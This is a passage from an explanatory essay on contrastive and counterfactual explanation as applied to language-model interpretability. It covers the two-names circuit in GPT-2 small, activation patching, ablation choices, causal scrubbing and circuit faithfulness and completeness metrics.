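Lipton turned this idea into a rule in 1990, which he called the difference condition. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) adapts it for AI. Under this rule, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to cite a cause of P that had no counterpart in the events that ended without Q. In the two-names task, the explanation could be that the name mover heads copied "Mary" and no heads copied "John" as strongly.

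An explanation that works for one contrast can be useless for another. Suppose an image classifier labels a bird as a crow. The bird's beak, feathers and wings help to explain why the label is "crow" rather than "dog", but they don't explain why it is "crow" rather than "magpie", since magpies have them too. Miller says the second explanation has to mention something like the magpie's white colouring.

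People can also explain the wrong contrast without noticing. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. A researcher makes the same mistake by offering the two-names circuit to someone who wants to know why the model produces a name at all.

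Some philosophers think "rather than" adds nothing. In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question with no contrast in it. Lipton replied that Temple's version requires too much, since answering it would take a full explanation of P, including the oxygen, and a separate explanation of why Q didn't happen.

Miller also distinguishes questions about an imagined alternative ("Why 'Mary' rather than 'John' on this prompt?") from questions about two things that both happened ("Why 'Mary' on this prompt but 'John' on that one?"). He thinks AI research has neglected the second kind. Circuit researchers are well placed to answer such questions because they can run the network on both prompts and read every activation.

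### What-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward proposed a related test in 2003. An explanation has to answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, which means that it must tell people how the outcome would change if the factors it cites changed. For example, the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire has the strength

E = λ / (2πrε₀)

where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the distance halves the field. Physicists derive this formula from Coulomb's law, and they can use the same law to work out the field if someone bends the wire into a loop. The wire's colour doesn't belong in the explanation, because repainting the wire would leave the field as it was. Similarly, a man who takes birth control pills doesn't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, since he wouldn't get pregnant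 without them either.

Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, combined the contrastive view of what people want explained with a counterfactual view of what explains it. In 2010 he and Jaakko Kuorikoski used the combination to compare explanations. They assess an explanation's power by the range of what-if questions it answers and by how much those questions matter, and they separate five ways in which one explanation can be better than another:

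- Non-sensitivity: it continues to hold when background conditions change.
- Precision: it separates the outcome from closely similar alternatives.
- Factual accuracy: it contains fewer falsehoods.
- Integration: it connects with more of what people already know.
- Cognitive salience: people can follow it and reason with it.

The virtues of an explanation, such as accuracy and ease of use, often conflict. A list of every multiplication in GPT-2 small would be fully accurate and precise, but nobody could use it to work out what the model would do with three names in the prompt without running the model. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski treat understanding as the ability to draw inferences, so on their account the list would give people very little understanding. They also count accuracy as one virtue among several, so a partly false template could be a better explanation than a more accurate rival.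 Researchers have to measure how much accuracy is lost with a particular circuit and what people can infer in return.

Woodward's test also bears on whether an explanation has to fit many cases. Suppose a set of generalisations explains how a neural circuit works in one kind of animal, and biologists then find the same circuit in many others. Woodward denies that this deepens the original explanation, because it adds no information about what the first animal's circuit depends on. If he is right, a circuit found in a single language model could explain that model's behaviour without being a template for anything else. Finding the circuit in ten more models would make the explanation more useful, but wouldn't make it a better explanation of the first model's behaviour.

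### Comparing mechanisms

Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel proposed a procedure in 2021 for working out which features of a mechanism answer a contrastive question. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, restate it with the example of a neuron whose impulse always peaks at 30 mV rather than higher:

1. Find the actual mechanism, meaning all the parts, activities and organisation that make up this neuron's impulse.
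2. Find the mechanisms that would produce a peak above 30 mV.
3. Choose the mechanism from step 2 that is most similar to the actual one.
4. List the differences between those two mechanisms, keeping only differences that all the mechanisms from step 2 share.

The resulting list is the complete explanation for that question, even if it leaves out most of the neuron. Step 4 needs its restriction because a peak above 30 mV could be 31 mV, 50 mV or even 3,967 mV. Suppose the most similar mechanism has more sodium channels and a slightly longer axon than the actual neuron. If some of the other high-peaking mechanisms have shorter axons, axon length doesn't explain why the peak is 30 mV rather than higher, so it comes off the list.

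Krickel and colleagues call the procedure a regulative ideal, since nobody can survey every possible mechanism. For a language model, though, researchers can produce some of the mechanisms in step 2 at will. If they change "John gave a drink to" to "Mary gave a drink to" and nothing else in the prompt, the same weights should now favour "John". Each token position in GPT-2 draws only on itself and earlier positions, so every activation before the changed word is identical in the two runs, and step 4 removes them all. The model couldn't answer without those activations, but like the oxygen in the barn, they don't distinguish this outcome from the other.

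Step 4 causes trouble if one takes "all" literally. Changing the prompt is one way to get "John", and disabling the S-inhibition heads on the original prompt might be another. The repeated name is then no longer a shared difference, because it is "John" in both the original run and the disabled one. With more ways to get "John", the shared differences move closer to the output, until the only one left is that the logit of "John" is higher than the logit of "Mary", which is true but explains nothing. To get a useful answer, researchers have to limit step 2 to a sensible range of alternatives, such as other prompts built from the same template, and should state that range.

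### A worked example

In a hypothetical network, part A adds 3 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", and part B adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" only. Neither part affects the logit of "the".

For "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?", A contributes 3 − 3 = 0 and B contributes 2 − 0 = 2. For "Why 'Mary' rather than 'the'?", A contributes 3 − 0 = 3 and B contributes 2 − 0 = 2. So A is irrelevant to the first question but contributes more than B to the second, although the network is the same.

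Suppose the rest of the network gives "Mary" a logit of 9, "John" 10 and "the" 13.5. Removing each part in turn gives these results:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" − "John" | "Mary" − "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14 | 13 | 13.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Without A | 11 | 10 | 13.5 | +1 | −2.5 |
| Without B | 12 | 13 | 13.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

Removing part A does not change the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", while removing part B reverses it. Removing either part makes the model prefer "the" to "Mary". A circuit diagram containing only B could therefore be a complete explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but it would omit A, the largest part of the explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "the".

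Whether B counts as a difference-maker also depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes. If the rest of the network already put "Mary" 4 ahead of "John" and B raised the lead to 6, "Mary" would stay ahead without B. B would then explain why the lead is 6 rather than 4, but not why "Mary" is ahead. Researchers who report changes in the logit difference are explaining the size of the lead, though their readers may well assume they are explaining which name is ahead.

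The arithmetic is simple because A and B don't interact, as the parts of a real transformer often do.

Even with a clear contrast, scientists have to show that their list of relevant parts is complete. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, observed that philosophers had demanded all the relevant features without saying how to show that a description includes them. He suggested simulating the mechanism with a mathematical model built from only the parts and properties in the description, to check whether it can produce the phenomenon. A successful simulation shows that the parts are sufficient but not that each one is relevant, because a model that included irrelevant parts would also succeed.

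### Objections to contrasts

Kohár and Krickel accept Craver and Kaplan's basic idea but think it needs changing, because Craver and Kaplan treat the phenomenon itself as a contrast. This leads to three problems:

- The Odd Ontology Problem: the world would have to contain strange items such as "peaking at 30 mV rather than higher", half of which never happens.
- The Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem: a single nerve impulse would need a separate mechanism for each of the endless contrasts people could draw.
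- The Ontic Completeness Problem: some mechanists hold that the mechanism itself does the explaining, and not a description of it. A mechanism in the world has no gaps, so it is hard to see how it could be more or less complete.

All three problems seem to go away if the contrast is part of the question rather than the phenomenon. The impulse then has one mechanism, and different features of it are relevant to different questions. Krickel and colleagues accordingly hold that being part of the mechanism is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be relevant. This also eases the dispute over whether a network has a single correct explanation, since a network could have one mechanism and as many correct explanations as there are questions about it.

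People choose the contrasts, but this doesn't make relevance a matter of taste, because once they have fixed the question, the answer depends on the network. According to Miller, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and the contrast is what they had expected. Their expectations can be silly, but in the worked example, removing B reverses the preference between the names whatever anyone expected.

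Researchers' freedom to choose the contrast is more dangerous when they choose it after finding the circuit. They could make a very partial circuit look complete by searching for a pair of tokens on which the effects of everything they left out cancel. "Mary rather than John" is a reasonable contrast because "John" is the mistake one would expect the model to make, and Wang and colleagues built the task around that contrast. A circuit that was complete only for "Mary rather than some obscure token" would be much less interesting.

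Kohár and Krickel also need a way to decide which mechanism is most similar. They use edit distance, which is the number of additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one thing into another. Turning "dogged" into "froggy" takes four edits. For mechanisms, the count depends on the units. Replacing one attention head in GPT-2 small is a single edit if the units are heads, and nearly 200,000 if they are individual weights. Two researchers using different units could therefore disagree about which alternative is closest.

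The choice of contrasting mechanism has a large effect when researchers compare the actual run with only one or two others, as they usually do. For example, comparing the two-names prompt with a recipe for soup would turn up thousands of differences, almost none of them relevant to why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". On a strict reading of step 4, the choice doesn't matter and step 3 is unnecessary, because a researcher will find a difference shared by all the contrasting mechanisms whichever one she starts with.

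### Which parts, and how far down?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no principled way to separate good explanations from terrible ones. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, channels open at the receiving end, sodium rushes in, and a wave of further openings travels along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release. She constructs three bad models that also have organised parts and connect the input to the output.

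Franklin-Hall discusses three models of release in a neuron. One replaces some of the textbook steps with a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the process but doesn't cause the release. Another divides the neuron into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The last describes every atom. Mechanists want to exclude these models by requiring real causes, natural parts and the right level of detail, but Franklin-Hall thinks they haven't explained what any of these requirements means.

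The four chunks are the hardest to exclude. Craver's main test for a component is that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. A quarter of a neuron passes this test easily, and so would a quarter of GPT-2 small. Someone could divide the model's 12 layers into four blocks of three and explain the output "Mary" by saying that the prompt changes the first block, which changes the second, and so on to the output. Each of these causal claims is true.

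What-if questions are a better test of relevance here than contrasts. The four-block model can offer a contrast, since "the third block was in a state that leads to 'Mary' rather than one that leads to 'John'" describes a difference-maker by most standards. But it answers hardly any what-if questions, whereas an account of the S-inhibition heads can be used to predict what happens if someone swaps the names or moves the repeated one. Attention heads are also less arbitrary than quarter-neurons, because the network's designers built them as separate units. However, training may spread one job over several heads or give one head several jobs, and then heads would be the wrong units for an explanation.

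Woodward's what-if test can also favour too much detail. Franklin-Hall and the philosopher Brad Weslake have objected that the lowest-level description will always answer the most what-if questions, so the test should favour atoms over channels. Franklin-Hall calls the general difficulty the stop problem. Mechanists think that describing the parts inside a black box improves an explanation, so they need a reason not to describe the parts of those parts as well.

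The four-step procedure provides a partial reason. The exact position of each atom will vary among the mechanisms that produce the contrasting outcome, so atomic positions mostly drop out at step 4. Woodward gives another reason, that a coarse variable can screen off finer ones. Once we know a gas's temperature and pressure, knowing its molecules' individual velocities barely helps us predict its other large-scale properties. A coarse description of a network could screen off finer details in the same way if, for example, many different activation patterns produced the same attention to "John" and the same answer.

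Screening off can't be the only test of relevance, however. A transformer's logits depend only on the final residual stream, so anyone who knows that stream can calculate the answer without the earlier activations. But the final stream alone doesn't explain the answer well. The test is more useful for comparing coarse and fine descriptions of the same stage of the computation than for deciding which stages to include.

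*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* argues, against the assumption behind this discussion, that adding information always improves an explanation. According to the paper, it seems otherwise only because people confuse an explanation's two parts. The base states the facts, and the link is a conditional that leads from facts of that kind to the outcome. Suppose Bob's cough annoys a conductor who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The best explanation has a detailed base, "Bob coughed", and a general link, "if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed". Leaving Bob out of the link adds information, because the general link covers everyone's coughs and not only his.

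On this view, all the activations in a run could go into the base, while the link would mention only the ones that matter. This reconciles the two sides but changes little for interpretability, because anyone with the weights can print out the base. The hard part is finding the link, and both this view and the contrastive one leave details out of it.

### Properties of the whole network

The difference-makers discussed so far have been individual parts or what they do. Some philosophers think the pattern of connections as a whole can make the difference instead, and they call such explanations topological. A typical topological property is average path length, the mean number of links on the shortest route between pairs of nodes. It belongs to the whole network and not to any node, which is awkward for mechanists, who usually explain the behaviour of a whole by its parts.

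Krickel and colleagues developed their argument to deal with this case. They discuss a 2017 study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues, who modelled the brain as a network of 90 regions connected by synchronised activity in five frequency bands. The regions that are hubs in healthy people (those with unusually many connections) had lost more of their central position in patients with worse cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues think the question is why some patients have cognitive deficits and others don't, and the answer is that the patients with deficits have more damaged hubs.

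Each patient's brain may have reached that state by losing different connections, so listing the connections patient by patient would add nothing to the answer. "Hub damage" is therefore the best available description of what the affected brains have in common and the others lack, rather than a filler term to be replaced with wiring details. The study found only correlations, as Krickel and colleagues acknowledge, so whether hub damage causes the deficits remains to be shown.

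In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) looks for similar explanations in AI. His clearest case is a toy classifier by Chris Olah that has to separate two groups of points on a line. The middle group runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and the outer group lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. With a single smooth, steadily rising unit in each hidden layer, the network can stretch or squeeze the line but can't reorder the points. The middle group stays between the two halves of the outer group, so no single cut-off separates them, however many layers the network has. Two hidden units are enough, because one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a point belongs to the middle group if the first is on and the second off.

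This fully passes the what-if test, because the failure follows mathematically from the number of units. It is less convincing as evidence that topology explains something mechanisms can't, because the number of units in a layer is a fact about the network's parts, and Rabiza grants that the topological and causal descriptions coincide in a network this simple.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Stier and Granitzer trained 10,000 networks with randomly generated wiring to recognise handwritten digits, and found that networks with a wider spread of path lengths tended to be more accurate. Rabiza thinks there are good reasons to expect this, since short paths help signals pass through the network and long ones allow more processing, but nobody had varied path lengths while holding everything else fixed.

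Gabrielsson and Carlsson came closer to a proper test. They noticed that the first-layer filters of image networks tend to form a loop of edge detectors at different angles. When they fixed the filters to an ideal version of this loop and trained the network on handwritten digits, it recognised photographs of house numbers much better than a network with random filters or one that learned its own. This shows that adding the loop helps, but they didn't test removing it from a network that had already learned it. Rabiza concludes that many of his cases are only candidate explanations.

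Krickel and colleagues count successful topological explanations as mechanistic if the topological term captures the relevant differences between mechanisms, while Rabiza sees topological explanation as a separate and generally non-causal kind. Both require that a change in the topological property would change the outcome, so a researcher would look for much the same evidence either way.

A global difference-maker would be a problem for circuits, since a diagram of 26 heads can't easily show how the whole network is connected. But Rabiza's larger cases mostly concern why one network is more accurate or generalises better than another. Asking why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" rather than "John" on a given prompt involves a different contrast, and the network's overall wiring is the same whichever name it outputs.

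## How is relevance tested inside a network?

Researchers find out which parts of a network affect its output by changing them and checking whether the output changes. Reading the activations isn't enough, because they can contain information that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might manage it, but this wouldn't show that the pond uses the word. They follow Woodward in holding that one variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

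### Activation patching

The standard experiment needs two prompts. The clean prompt leads to the answer that researchers want to explain, and the corrupted prompt is nearly the same but leads to the contrasting answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experiment has three steps:

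1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the saved clean value.

If the third run gives "Paris", that part helps to explain why the model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome". In the two-names task, researchers can make the corrupted prompt by changing "John gave a drink to" to "Mary gave a drink to". They score a patch by how much of the gap between the first two runs it closes:

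score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch. The score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so patching this one part reverses three quarters of the drop caused by the corruption. The scores of different parts needn't add up to 1, because if an early head affects the answer only through a later head, both can score 1.

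The choice of prompts determines which differences activation patching can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between these prompts will find the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It won't find whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that part does the same thing on both prompts. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark, while patching it with activations from an Italian translation locates the parts that process the language.

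So a score of 0.75 shows that a part matters to one contrast, but not what the part does. Low scores elsewhere also don't show that the rest of the network plays no role. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that activation patching in general can miss a part that is critical to the task, because the part's activation never differs within a pair.

### Restoring and breaking

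The procedure above, called denoising, restores clean values in a corrupted run to test whether a part is enough to bring the answer back. Researchers can also copy corrupted values into a clean run, called noising, to test whether the part is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that restoring parts of a network and breaking them can give opposite results. Suppose a network gives the right answer only if parts A and B both have their clean values. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but breaking either part destroys the answer. If either clean part is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one does nothing.

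In the first case, A carries information the network needs, yet restoring A doesn't change the output. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, is therefore too quick to conclude that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else.

Restoring can also attribute one part's contribution to another. In a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its saved activation already reflects the head's contribution. In the extreme case, restoring the whole final residual stream at the last position always scores 1 without explaining how the network produces the answer.

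### Three kinds of ablation

Researchers also test parts by ablation, which replaces a part's activation with something else. The what-if question they are testing depends on the replacement they choose. Suppose a head outputs 6 when the right name is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". Later parts subtract 5 and add the result to the logit difference, so the head normally contributes +1 on a "Mary" prompt.

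| Ablation | What if the head had... | Head's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 | +1 |
| Zero | output nothing? | 0 | −5 |
| Mean | output its average over many prompts? | 5 | 0 |
| Resample | responded to a "John" prompt instead? | 4 | −1 |

Zero ablation makes the head look six times as important as mean ablation does, but only because later parts always subtract 5. The head never outputs zero in normal use. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that when performance drops after a zero ablation, nobody can tell whether the part mattered or the unusual value caused the drop.

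Mean ablation removes the information that varies across a set of prompts and keeps what they share, so the prompts must be chosen to suit the question. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, because ordinary two-name prompts all repeat a name and their average would preserve that information. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

Resample ablation is the same operation as noising. It replaces a part's value with another that the part actually produces, and the researcher can choose exactly which difference between prompts to test. This makes it the closest of the three to the contrastive questions philosophers discuss.

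### Testing the arrows

Changing a head's output affects every later component that draws on it, so ordinary patching can't establish which arrows belong in a circuit diagram. Head A might affect the answer only through head B, or it might affect the answer directly while B uses A's output to strengthen the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish these two arrangements.

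Path patching separates the effect that component A has through component B from A's other effects. The researcher replaces the output B receives from A with A's output from another prompt, leaves A's other effects unchanged, and observes what the model does.

Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to work backwards through GPT-2 small. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found the name movers. Next, they looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend and found the S-inhibition heads. Finally, they looked for heads that supply the S-inhibition heads with information. These included the duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first.

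### Testing what a part does

To test a claim about what a part does, researchers can replace its activation with one that ought to be equivalent if the claim is true. Wang and colleagues thought that the heads feeding the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. Patching in these heads' outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs that carried a different position had at least 88% of that effect. These results are much better evidence that the heads pass on a position than a high patching score would be, because the claim could easily have failed the test.

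Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies this idea to an entire hypothesis at once. The researcher states what each connection in the circuit carries. An algorithm then replaces the value on each of these connections with one from a randomly chosen input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, and replaces the values on supposedly irrelevant connections with ones from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour survives. The procedure therefore tests whether the model would still do the task if every detail that is irrelevant under the hypothesis had been different.

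This is a demanding test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports early results in which even one of the test's conditions was much harder to meet than mean ablation, although the researchers had trained their networks to have unusually simple wiring.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more general theory. It treats the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models, one detailed and one simple, and matches each variable in the algorithm to a set of neurons. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding results.

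One example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the first pair matches and another for the second pair, then checks whether the two variables have the same value. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, four neurons correspond to each variable.

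The test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input. Here is one such test, with shapes chosen for illustration:

- Base input: square, square; triangle, pentagon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false".
- Source input: square, triangle; square, square. The first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the output is again "false".
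- Intervention: on the base input, give the first variable its value from the source input. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm outputs "true".

Copying the four matching neurons from the source run into the base run should therefore make the network output "true", even though it doesn't do so on either input alone. Randomly damaging the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern across many inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

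In the two-names task, the variable to swap would be the repeated name, and GPT-2 small's answer should change in the same way as the algorithm's. Ablation can't establish this because, according to Geiger and colleagues, it shows whether a model uses a concept but not how. Causal scrubbing can't establish a full match between the network and the algorithm either, because it doesn't intervene on the algorithm. Even if the two answers matched on every swap, a different algorithm might match the network equally well.

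### Scoring a whole circuit

Researchers need to test a circuit as a whole as well as its parts. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. M stands for the full model, C for the circuit, and F for the average logit difference after ablating everything outside the set in brackets. The symbol \ means "without".

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the whole model.
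- Circuit completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit, so the circuit and the model still agree when the same parts are missing from both.
- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the other parts for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each part then makes a difference in at least some condition.

Faithfulness isn't enough. For example, suppose two heads, A and B, each supply 4, and the output is the larger of the two values. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 4, because the other still supplies 4.

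| Parts removed | Model (A and B) | Circuit with A only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete because removing A leaves an output of 0 in the circuit and 4 in the model. Adding B fixes this. The larger circuit is also minimal, even though removing A changes nothing while B is present, because removing A after B lowers the output from 4 to 0. The definition of minimality mentions K to account for such cases.

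Testing every subset K quickly becomes impractical. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and more if each head is counted separately at each token position. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps between their circuit and the model when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. They then built K one part at a time, choosing parts that widened the gap, and found large gaps. Anyone who reports that a circuit is complete should therefore say how thoroughly they searched for such gaps.

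Recent papers often use a weaker test under the same or a similar name. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness by removing the whole circuit and checking that the model then performs as badly as if everything were removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls much the same test "necessity (completeness)". *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a version called "kill" because the intact model may hardly depend on a faithful circuit.

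All three check only the case where K is the entire circuit. This exposes the circuit with only A but misses other kinds of backup. Suppose the behaviour requires B and either A or a backup head D. A circuit of A and B is faithful, and removing both from the model destroys the behaviour, so the circuit passes. But removing only A makes the circuit fail, while the model still produces the behaviour using B and D.

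Even the full completeness test can miss omitted heads whose effects cancel, as can the usual ablation of everything outside the circuit. If these heads don't affect the parts in the circuit, their effects still cancel whichever set K of circuit parts the test removes, because the heads all stay in the model and out of the circuit. To catch them, researchers also have to vary the omitted parts.

These tests are still informative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that each of its 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of arrows of the same size that it was compared with. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 blog post, describes a toy network in which several candidate circuits tied with perfect scores when the author patched the circuit itself, but scored differently when the author patched everything outside it.

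### Backup causes

Philosophers have dealt with redundancy for decades. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces causal interpretability to David Lewis's 1973 account, on which one event depends on another if it would happen given the other and wouldn't happen without it. Suppose two people throw stones at a window and hit it at the same moment. The window would have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw, but it would be absurd to say that neither contributed. Heads A and B are redundant in the same way.

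If the second person only stands ready to throw in case the first one doesn't, Lewis could handle the case with chains of dependence. The window's breaking depends on the first stone's flight, and the flight depends on the throw, even though the window would have broken without it. Chains don't help with the simultaneous stones, because the breaking doesn't depend on either flight.

Networks can have both kinds of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads, they found that backup heads took over. Researchers can measure what a name mover normally contributes by removing it while holding the backup heads at their original values, as path patching does. This fails when both heads are already active, as with A and B, because holding B at 4 keeps the output at 4. Researchers then have to remove the heads together, or start from a corrupted run and restore each one separately.

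It isn't obvious that an explanation must include backups. A backup head that did nothing on this prompt seems irrelevant to why the model answered "Mary", though it is essential to explaining what the model would do after damage to a name mover. Circuit completeness requires an account of behaviour after damage, so a circuit can fail the test and still be a good account of an ordinary run. A circuit that leaves out B can't be defended this way, because B was already doing the same work as A in the ordinary run.

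### How much the choices matter

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower", and the other adds random noise to the numbers that encode the word. In GPT-2 XL, the noise method produced a clear peak around layer 16, which suggested that MLP layers recall facts there. The peak largely disappeared with word swapping. The two methods also identified different sets of heads in the two-names task, and each found only one of the three name movers when logit difference was the measure.

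The measure can also mislead. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. A patch that scrambles the model so that it gives both names the same logit produces a difference of 0 and scores (0 + 2) / 6 = 0.33. The patch appears to restore a third of the behaviour, although it supplies no information about the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer logit difference to the alternatives, but they recommend checking the two logits separately. Probabilities have a different problem, because the same rise in logit difference changes them by different amounts depending on the starting point. If only two answers are possible, a rise of 2 can take the right one from 27% to 73%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%.

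Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that the same problem affects whole circuits. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated arrows outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered them. The score also depended on the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

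The order of the arithmetic also affected the scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or about 85%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. In the actual data, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from known code, so the correct circuit is known. One of them computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One arrow in this network carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. The arrow belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers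 had counted it as an error when circuit-finding algorithms missed such arrows. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search, all three algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly. They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

Differences between zero and resample ablation results do little damage to circuits, because the two methods are used for different questions and their results should differ. Variation from the order of averaging or the size of the sample is a real weakness, because those choices don't correspond to any difference in what people want explained.

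Later researchers have partly acted on this. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit and its patching method together. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as a joint product of the model and the procedure that found it, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are less concerned about extreme scores on individual prompts. They argue that most of these come from how the score is defined rather than from faults in the circuit, as with the 500% above, where the model's own difference was close to zero.

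The choice of ablation method matters much less when several methods give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a model picks up "off-by-one addition" from examples such as 1 + 1 = 3. When the researchers removed a small group of heads, the model went back to ordinary addition, whether they used zero ablation, mean ablation or values specific to each example.

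### Activations the network would never produce

All these experiments can put a network into a state that no prompt would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric proof. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) produces (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally.

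A patch can move an activation in a direction that later layers ignore, which does no harm. But it can also switch on a pathway that the network never uses on real prompts. The patch then produces the predicted answer for the wrong reason, and the researcher takes it as support for a false hypothesis. Zhang and Nanda found a possible example of unnatural inputs giving a misleading result. When they corrupted prompts with noise, one of the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small appeared to make the model worse at the two-names task, although other evidence shows that it helps.

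Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect false successes. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. After a successful intervention, they could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer changed. Measuring how far a patched activation was from natural ones didn't reliably reveal the false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing.

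They had more success with a test on later neurons. The test limits these neurons to the range of values they take in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but poorly in several cases where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

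Methods that search for a successful intervention were especially likely to rely on the planted pathways. Distributed alignment search learns which direction in a network's activations to swap to get the answer a proposed algorithm predicts. When Liu and Chen trained it on the "he" or "she" task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Optimising for that answer rewards any route to it, including one the model doesn't normally use.

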